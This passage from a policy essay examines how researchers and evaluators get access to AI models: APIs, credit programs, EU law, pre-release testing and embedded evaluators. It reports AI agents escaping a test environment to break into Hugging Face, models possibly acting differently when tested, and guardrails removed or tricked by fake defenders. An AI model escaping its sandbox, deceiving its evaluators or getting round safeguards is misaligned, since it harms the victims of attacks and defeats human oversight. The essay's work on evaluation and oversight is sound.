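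Researchers also cannot answer many questions with weights alone. Kapoor and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to know whether a model amplifies a bias must compare it with its training data. Few companies allow that. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose. Five had published the weights of their leading model, but only IBM had also released code that lets outsiders train and run it. Of these five, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are more influential, averaged 30.

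The index covers only companies, but some of the most open models come from other organizations. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, published Olmo 3 with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The same year, Swiss public institutions published Apertus, trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. The dialect researcher could study the training data and checkpoints of models like these without asking anyone's permission.

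Retraining a model to test an explanation is expensive even when the data and code are public. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would cost around $6 million at February 2024 prices.

### Public APIs

An API customer can run a study without getting it approved or telling the developer what they are looking for, which makes APIs valuable for finding unforeseen harms. Qi and colleagues, for example, ran their fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo as ordinary customers. The studies of dialect prejudice and of safeguards in different languages also relied mainly on model outputs.

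Several rules limit this freedom. OpenAI offers its API only in listed countries, and since 2025 it has required organizations to verify themselves with a government ID before using some models and features. Verification helps the company trace abuse, but it excludes people without an accepted document and deters those who want to stay anonymous. Terms of use also forbid many requests that a tester would want to try, and a developer may close the account of someone who tries them.

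Safety filters change what a customer can observe. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who used models without them to simulate how people behave online, including how they insult each other. Most closed models would have suppressed the insults.

### Application programs

The main application programs make the public API cheaper but do not give researchers deeper access. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes credits of up to $1,000 for people at universities, research nonprofits and other research organizations. OpenAI says it is especially interested in applicants with few resources. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program* describes free credits for work on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). Anthropic's separate program for scientists also screens applications for biological dangers.

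| Program | Who can apply | Models | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers with an affiliation, in countries the API supports | Public models | March, June, September and December |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Standard models | First Monday of each month |
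| Anthropic AI for Science | Academic and nonprofit scientists on topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Standard models | First Monday of each month |

The amount of testing $1,000 buys depends on the type of test. If one question and answer cost a cent, $1,000 pays for 100,000 exchanges, more than three times the 29,800 prompts in the earlier example of testing 200 languages. If each task for an agent costs $5, it pays for 200 tasks, which give about an 87% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of tasks. OpenAI's fund for open-source software projects offers more, up to $25,000 in credits per project, according to the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.

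Timing can be a greater obstacle than money. A researcher who just misses OpenAI's June review has to wait until September, and OpenAI warns that credits can take up to four more weeks to arrive. By then the company may have changed the model. The credits expire after a year, and recipients can't renew them.

Both companies also apply their usual rules to the researchers they support. Anthropic does not exempt them from its usage policy and takes action when the share of prompts that violate it reaches a threshold. A study like that of Qi and colleagues would consist almost entirely of such prompts.

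A more basic problem is that these programs select for harms the developer already has in mind. Alignment is a broad topic, but a linguist who suspects a model of caste prejudice might reasonably conclude that Anthropic's program doesn't cover that work. OpenAI's rules allow a wider range of topics but require an affiliation, so the nurse would need a partner at a university or nonprofit. Applicants to Anthropic's science program have little recourse, since the *AI for Science Program Rules* make the company's decisions final.

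Outsiders can't easily tell whom these programs turn down, because the companies do not appear to publish acceptance rates. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer adequately disclosed how they give credits to researchers. They judged OpenAI's disclosure inadequate because it had not explained how it chooses among eligible applicants or committed to a timeframe for its decisions.

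Only Amazon and IBM gave figures on specialized access, such as early or deeper access, by type of organization. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic named the American and British government institutes that had tested Claude 4 early, but gave no figures for customers. Anthropic questioned whether the number of early customers reflects how responsible a company is. That objection is reasonable for customers, but figures for academics and nonprofits would show whether anyone outside government and business had examined the model before its launch.

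The index measures disclosure, so a company can earn the point for credits by stating clearly that it gives none. Five points out of 13 therefore do not mean that only five companies help researchers.

### A review board and a legal right to data

In all these programs, the developer decides alone. In 2022, Liang and colleagues proposed a Foundation Models Review Board that would give other people a say. The dialect study would pass through it in five steps.

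1. The developer publishes a call that describes the available models and the research it considers most critical.
2. The researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages that explains the dialect study, the access and computing power it needs, and how the team will manage ethical and security risks.
3. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, judge the proposal's merit, importance and ethics. They can question the researcher and negotiate a different kind of access before the board makes its recommendation.
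4. The developer approves, rejects or defers the proposal.
5. If it approves, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

The board would judge one researcher, purpose and model at a time, which is easier than judging openness in general. Shared norms would emerge from many such decisions. Researchers would also link to related proposals they had sent to other developers, so that reviewers could coordinate.

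The developer still makes the final decision. It could reject a proposal that the board supported, and the only consequence would be that the wider community knew about the disagreement. Liang and colleagues favor openness by default but let the board decide whether proposals, reviews and decisions should be public. If the board kept them confidential, the developer could refuse an embarrassing study with almost no consequences.

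A developer that names the most critical topics in its call for proposals steers researchers toward the harms it expects. A researcher with only a vague suspicion would also struggle to write a convincing proposal. Liang and colleagues suggest that early results on smaller models would help. The dialect researcher could first get such results through an ordinary API account.

Reviewing proposals also takes time. If 1,000 people apply in a year and three reviewers each spend two hours on every proposal, the board needs 6,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for three people.

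An earlier idea was for a neutral board to oversee staged release, so that a developer would not decide alone when a model was ready for a wider audience. In 2019, OpenAI discussed staged release and internal review with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits. But nobody appears to have set up either board, and developers still run their own programs.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers a different model for deciding who gets access. It lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, which are those the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the study's funding, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. The study must concern systemic risks in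 the EU, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights, or the measures a service takes against them.

A national regulator, not the company, approves the researcher and sends the request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The regulator decides whether to accept the changes, so the company doesn't have the final veto that the review board would have left it. Article 40 requires the company to provide data, but it creates no general right to obtain a model's weights or to fine-tune the model.

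Article 40 can apply to a chatbot that operates as part of a designated platform, as Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, does on X. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation under the same law into how X had introduced Grok's functions. A separate chatbot comes under Article 40 only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold, but in early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. A designation could help the dialect researcher by opening access to usage records, which an API doesn't provide.

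### The misuse objection and the marginal-risk reply

Letting more people examine a model also lets more people misuse it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case against publishing weights.

Future models may help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. For ordinary software, publishing the code has usually helped defenders more than attackers, because many people look for bugs and anyone can fix them. Seger and colleagues expect highly capable models to be different, for four reasons. Attackers can remove a published model's safeguards and fine-tune it to add dangerous abilities. They can study the weights to find weaknesses they would otherwise miss. Finding and fixing a model's flaws is slow, and a fix is often hard to design. Once a fix exists, nobody can make users install it. A hospital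 still running an old downloaded copy of Whisper, for example, would not benefit from OpenAI's 2023 improvement to its own service.

Developers also cannot withdraw published weights if they later discover a grave danger. Seger and colleagues accepted that the models of 2023 had not crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks and that openness had generally done more good than harm. They concluded that some later models should not be open, at least initially, and that developers could get many of the same benefits through staged release and structured access. Their objection therefore applies much more to publishing weights than to giving researchers an API.

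Kapoor, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues replied that a danger matters to this decision only to the extent that openness increases it. They call this increase the marginal risk. Suppose criminals send a million scam emails a day and filters stop 99% of them, so 10,000 arrive. If an open model helps criminals send 1.2 million and the filters still stop 99%, 12,000 arrive. The marginal risk is 2,000 emails, even though the model may have written far more. If the emails also get past the filters twice as often, 24,000 arrive and the marginal risk is 14,000.

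To estimate marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues ask six things:

1. Who might misuse the model, and how?
2. How large is the risk already?
3. What defenses exist?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to the risk?
5. How easily could new defenses respond?
6. What does the analysis assume, and how uncertain is it?

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Those six did not establish an added risk, though their conclusions may still be right. In their own analysis, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, since attackers and defenders had long used tools for this. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Open image models had already produced vast numbers of these, and the models run on an ordinary laptop.

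Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only known risks, which weakens the reply when the concern is unforeseen harm. Limited foresight is the main reason to let many people examine a model, but it is also a reason not to publish weights that nobody can recall. An API partly resolves this conflict, because the developer can withdraw the model if outsiders find something alarming.

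Marginal risk also depends on what other developers have already released. The first company to release a model with a dangerous ability adds a great deal of risk, but each later company can truthfully say that its own release changes almost nothing.

### The restrictions of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. It gave access only to selected organizations, through its Project Glasswing program. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these organizations used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

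The head start lasted about five months. By September, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similarly strong abilities. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple attacks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and benefits from the comparison. But Fasano and colleagues also cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

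Events have partly supported both sides. An open model now exists with the kind of ability Seger and colleagues feared, and nobody can recall it. Developers and researchers have also found that people do remove safeguards. In January, Vicens reported for Reuters in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that researchers had found hundreds of open models running with their guardrails removed.

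Kapoor and colleagues gave a low estimate for automated vulnerability detection because they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defense. Project Glasswing supported the first assumption for a few months. The second is now much more doubtful. However, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's capabilities and safeguards, not how many additional attacks it has caused, so its marginal risk remains unmeasured. GLM-5.3 also lowers the marginal risk of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, since an attacker who can download a similar model gains less from access to Mythos Preview.

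Anthropic used a different restriction for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June. If a request triggers a guardrail, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, the security specialist Matt Suiche complained that even asking for secure code could cause this switch. He suspected that the system reacts to keywords.

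The switch can distort research. Suppose that 40% of a researcher's prompts go to the weaker model, which fails on 10% of them, while Fable 5 fails on 2% of the rest. The researcher would measure a failure rate of

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%

This figure matches what users experience but is wrong for either model alone. A researcher who knows which model gave each answer can separate the two models' results, but still can't learn how Fable 5 would have handled the redirected prompts.

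Restrictions on closed models have led some security researchers to move to open ones. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) quotes Chris Thompson, head of the security firm RemoteThreat, as saying that restrictions change almost daily, even within the special programs that OpenAI and Anthropic run for security work. Thompson said this pushes serious researchers toward downloadable models such as GLM. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group explained that confirming a bug is real can require asking a model to exploit it.

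Others prefer open models for secrecy. Paolo Stagno of CrowdFense looks for vulnerabilities with models on local machines, so that a secret flaw can't leak to a cloud service or end up in training data. Looser guardrails would not bring Stagno's team back to cloud services for that work. These are a few people's experiences, so they don't show how many researchers have switched.

A case in July illustrates how guardrails can hinder defenders. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyze data while dealing with a rogue agent built on OpenAI's technology. Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue then argued that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, a position that also suits the company's business. But teiss' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*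 reports that hackers in recent attacks had tricked models by pretending to do legitimate defensive work. A developer that relaxes its guardrails for defenders may therefore relax them for attackers too.

Governments can restrict access further. In June, the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, at least partly because of a report that users could bypass their guardrails, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. Fable 5 returned to general use on July 1, but Begeek reported that month that only approved American organizations could use Mythos 5. Publicizing one flaw had helped reduce access for everyone else, including people who might have found others.

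The restrictions on Mythos also affected research that had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic gave access to organizations that could secure important software, and its researcher program excludes models that are not public, so a linguist who wanted to test Mythos Preview for dialect prejudice had no obvious way to apply. Anthropic had a good reason to limit the risk of hacking, but the restrictions also excluded most of the people who might have noticed harms it could not foresee.

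### What open models can tell us about closed ones

When researchers can't examine a closed model, they often study an open one instead. This works best when the flaw comes from something both models share, such as similar training methods. Emergent misalignment, for example, appeared in both open and closed models, and some attacks on open models also worked on closed ones. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, researcher Sirisha Rambhatla says that the leading open models are often not far behind the best closed ones and that closed models may have the same weaknesses.

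Flaws that depend on a particular company's choices are less likely to carry over from an open model to a closed one. The attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude, so anyone judging Claude by GLM's results would have greatly overestimated its weakness. The closed product may also have filters that the open model lacks, or safety training that its developer has never described.

A failure rate from an open model is therefore a poor estimate for a closed one, but the failure itself is worth testing for in the closed model. The dialect researcher could find the problem in several open models, use their weights to learn which wordings make it worse, and then try those wordings on the closed chatbot through its API. A failure found in open models from five unrelated companies would be more likely to appear in the closed one than a failure found in only one of those models.

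Finding no harm in open models is less informative than finding one, because larger models can have abilities that smaller ones lack. A more capable closed model may therefore pose a danger that no open model does.

One clear advantage of open models is that another team can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, because the developer cannot withdraw it. Seger and colleagues worry most about this inability to withdraw a model.

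## Access for selected evaluators: government institutes and evaluators inside companies

A linguist had no obvious way to test Mythos Preview for dialect prejudice, but a few organizations regularly examine models that the public can't use. Developers invite government institutes and specialist evaluators to test models before release, and since October 2026 some evaluators have worked inside the companies, on company laptops. These evaluators can see much more than an API customer can. But they are few, they usually agree with the developer beforehand on what to study, and most look for the same kinds of danger.

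### Testing before release

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what contracted testers receive. For GPT-5, outside teams got early checkpoints and some of OpenAI's own test results. Teams working on biological and cyber risks could use the model with and without its safeguards. Several organizations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which can reveal that a model deliberately did badly on a test.

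Sometimes outsiders review a test instead of running one. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone could make the model. The experiments needed more infrastructure than most outsiders have, so outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the company's methods and results. OpenAI changed its procedure in response and explained why it rejected some of their recommendations.

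In return, testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Excerpts from its contracts say that a model version is confidential, along with whatever the tester learned from it, if the public can't use that version on the planned date of publication. Early checkpoints usually never become public, so a tester who found something alarming in one would need OpenAI's written permission to publish it, even after the finished model had gone on sale. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then few people may still be using the model. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the results.

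Outside evaluators often have little time with a model before its release. Some have had more than 20 working days, others less than a week, and others none. At the reading pace estimated earlier, one person needs about 23 hours to judge one model's answers in a single language. A team with less than a week can run tests it has already prepared, but it has little chance to follow up a strange result.

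Government institutes don't depend on developers for income. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results themselves. They concentrated on biology, hacking and software development, where governments have expertise that few companies can match. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it works with both institutes. It also said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the versions it was preparing to launch.

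The American arrangements have since become more demanding and less transparent. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework works. The US government also reportedly asked in September that its own agencies test new models before the UK's institute does. If launch dates stay the same, the UK institute could lose some of its already short testing time, leaving it less able to catch the US agencies' mistakes.

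Tests tied to a launch also miss the months when only a developer's staff use a model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies instead of individual releases. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and, after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, wrote the public report. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically.

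METR has also checked a company's own account of its risks. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 risk report.

Deep access can be unsafe even when evaluators are chosen carefully. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that a model's activity had gone beyond the intended limits of the test in recent evaluations by two outside partners. Some such evaluations use model versions with lowered safeguards, so a mistake by a trusted tester can do more damage than the same mistake by an ordinary customer.

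### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to document attempts to make them fail, but it lets developers do this work themselves. Developers who sign the voluntary Code of Practice agree to also have qualified independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, with two exceptions.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if, for the risk in question, the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception may matter more than it appears to, because if every developer wants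 the same few organizations in the same month, some will be able to say truthfully that nobody was available.

Under the Code, an adequate number of independent evaluators should also get free access after release to the model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must publish its criteria for selecting them. The exception for models that are at least as safe applies here too.

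All of this concerns systemic risks. Signatories must always consider four: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for others, but each developer draws up its own list. Under the Code, an outside evaluator would examine the nurse's dialect problem only if the developer had already noticed it and classed it as systemic.

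Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). Its power over models not yet on sale is less certain. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers a company's internal testing (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026).

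The United States has no comparable law. In late September 2026, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and one of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A government evaluator would depend much less on the developer's goodwill than one the developer had invited.

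### Why evaluators want to work inside companies

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer's staff may have used it for months, and it could already have done serious harm inside the company. The danger also depends on precautions that an evaluator can't learn about by questioning the model, such as whether the company monitors every use of it and how staff respond to a warning. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, so records of their ordinary work can be more informative than another test.

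Apollo's example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The problem arose well before any final version existed, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. This is a good argument against relying on such tests, but weaker evidence that embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's own employees already had an employee's access and did not prevent it. Nobody can know whether outsiders inside the company would have asked different questions or spoken up sooner.

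Embedded evaluators can also find unforeseen harms because they read records and talk to engineers every day, and so can come across a problem without first having a theory about it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) similarly describes the role as watching models develop during training, following the decisions about them and looking for blind spots.

### The September pledges and the conditions for them

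In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. On September 12, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea". People have since disagreed about how far his statement committed OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls his statement a vow.

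OpenAI gave more detail on September 22. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants assessors to examine its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It consists of claims that can be tested against evidence, each naming the risks and conditions it covers. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the claims and whether staff kept to the conditions. OpenAI would get time to fix any problems before the assessors published their findings, and could request redactions.

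Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also bases assessments on testing a developer's claims. It warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if the company gives their findings little weight in its decisions.

Checking a company's claims is a good way to hold it to what it has said, but it is less suited to finding unforeseen harms, because a developer won't write a claim about a harm it hasn't thought of. Broader claims give evaluators more freedom to look for such harms. "The model did not deceive its testers during this training run" narrowly limits what an evaluator can investigate, whereas "Our tests cover the serious ways in which this model could fail" would let the evaluator look almost anywhere, since a single important failure that the tests had missed would disprove it.

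Evaluators need more than access and money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that they need expertise in how tests can go wrong and should hold no equity in the company they examine. Irene Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 release study and is now chief policy officer at Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that she also said that repeating a test may require the model's weights, and that evaluators who test only a model can miss the effects of the software around it.

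### What Anthropic has done since its pledge

Anthropic announced its first partner on September 18. Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will lead work including red teaming and tests of safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Accenture knows much more than most safety evaluators about how businesses use AI. But it earns money by helping clients deploy AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

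On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company equipment, desks, and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on risk. The company also works with SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risks, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

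Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories defined beforehand, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives customer data, confidential legal communications and model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing the removed information.

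METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. Critics quoted there still see possible conflicts of interest, point to the record of the auditing industry and want stronger government regulation. Anthropic instead compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks. An important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

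METR used this kind of access to estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders could not have learned this from an API. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

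Readers can't check most of the reasoning, however. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the limited categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

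EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and keep them independent. The proposal will need to be fairly specific because, as Anthropic acknowledged in September, there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### OpenAI's November pilot

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire (which studies how models work internally), and Transluce (a nonprofit research lab). The table compares the terms of these agreements with METR's terms at Anthropic.

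| Evaluator | Subject | Time and staff | Talking to employees | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, in training, tests and internal use | Four months, six people | Approved employees; others only after involving OpenAI | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
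| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training and alignment, studied through models' internal activity | Interpretability researchers | — | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in one large training run; a planned second assessment of monitoring | — | — | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff | Not among the published terms | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
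| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | Employees encouraged to share information | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and METR can comment on them |

METR has the most freedom of the four within its subject. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. But the first phase covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. If a company carries out ten such runs in a year and a problem is equally likely to arise in any one of them, a team confined to the largest run has a one in ten chance of examining the run with the problem. The largest run may well be the most dangerous, which would improve those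 odds.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. One limit is that Apollo can't publish a claim based only on a conversation. If an engineer says that OpenAI skipped a test, for example, Apollo has to establish this independently, perhaps from a record, or ask OpenAI to formally attest that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to surprise it.

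Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. Transluce gets access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and to their raw chains of thought. It can also read some of OpenAI's tests, safety case documents and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access, and the final report will list which requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

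The agreement prohibits Transluce from publishing what it finds in the internal-only model, so the public won't learn those results. The restriction covers work that no other outsider can do, because only people inside the company otherwise have access to that model. The committee will still learn the results and could act on them.

Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Researchers who help a developer fix its models can prevent a good deal of harm, but the public should not treat their work as an outside check.

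### The dispute over employee-like access

In their strongest complaints, critics compare the pilot with Altman's September statement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Von Arx considers those conversations important because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

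OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside evaluators, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. OpenAI also presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. The Accord calls only for a partnership with an outside evaluator, which is much less than Altman appeared to promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot does not meet the September commitment.

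A company has reasons to start with limited access. Internal messages contain trade secrets, customers' information and private remarks about colleagues, and each additional reader could leak them. Anthropic would have the same reasons, but it gave six outsiders roughly the same access as its own risk team.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed the Accord, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. The dismissals made the company's critics more suspicious. One of the researchers, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

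The three deny this and say they do not believe they dealt with outside parties beyond what their jobs required. Jasmine Wang said an error by OpenAI had left an executive's email accessible, and described opening a message by accident and reporting it within minutes. Mikita Balesni reported being told that the company had lost trust in him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch, who supports AI whistleblowers, as do his co-authors, sides with the three and notes that OpenAI repeated its accusation without publishing further evidence. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but either way other employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to evaluators, and the new arrangements depend on such conversations.

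Korbak later called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees and are not just hired for a specific job.

By December, Apollo, one of the four evaluators, was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had announced in November that it would look at training, tests and internal use. Researchers at Nightingale think the narrower scope could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. OpenAI says in its description of the pilot that it will give Apollo models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing power. Having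 all of these for only one part of one model's training would still leave most of Apollo's original questions open. The work has months to run, so OpenAI could still widen the scope. Apollo could complain only because its agreement lets it discuss the limits on its work, which testers under OpenAI's 2025 contracts might not have been free to do.

### Which unforeseen harms these evaluators can find

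Evaluators inside a company are well placed to find harms that appear before release. They can read the records of a training run and notice behavior that nobody had thought to test for. They can also discover that a monitoring system doesn't cover some internal use, or that the company's public account of a risk is too optimistic. Even a talented independent researcher could find almost none of this through an API account.

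These evaluators are badly placed to find many of the harms described in the earlier sections. Whisper's invented sentences, caste prejudice and the bad medical advice in a dialect all fall outside the subjects of OpenAI's four pilots. METR's wider access at Anthropic might let it investigate the nurse's suspicion if someone raised it, but six people who specialize in the risks of advanced AI are unlikely to think of it themselves. They also cannot foresee how a hospital's fine-tuning will change a model next year.

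Adding more evaluators of the same kind helps with some harms much more than others. Suppose that each of four teams has a 60% chance of noticing that a model deceives its testers, and a 1% chance of noticing that it gives worse medical advice in a dialect. If the teams work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices the deception is

1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 97%

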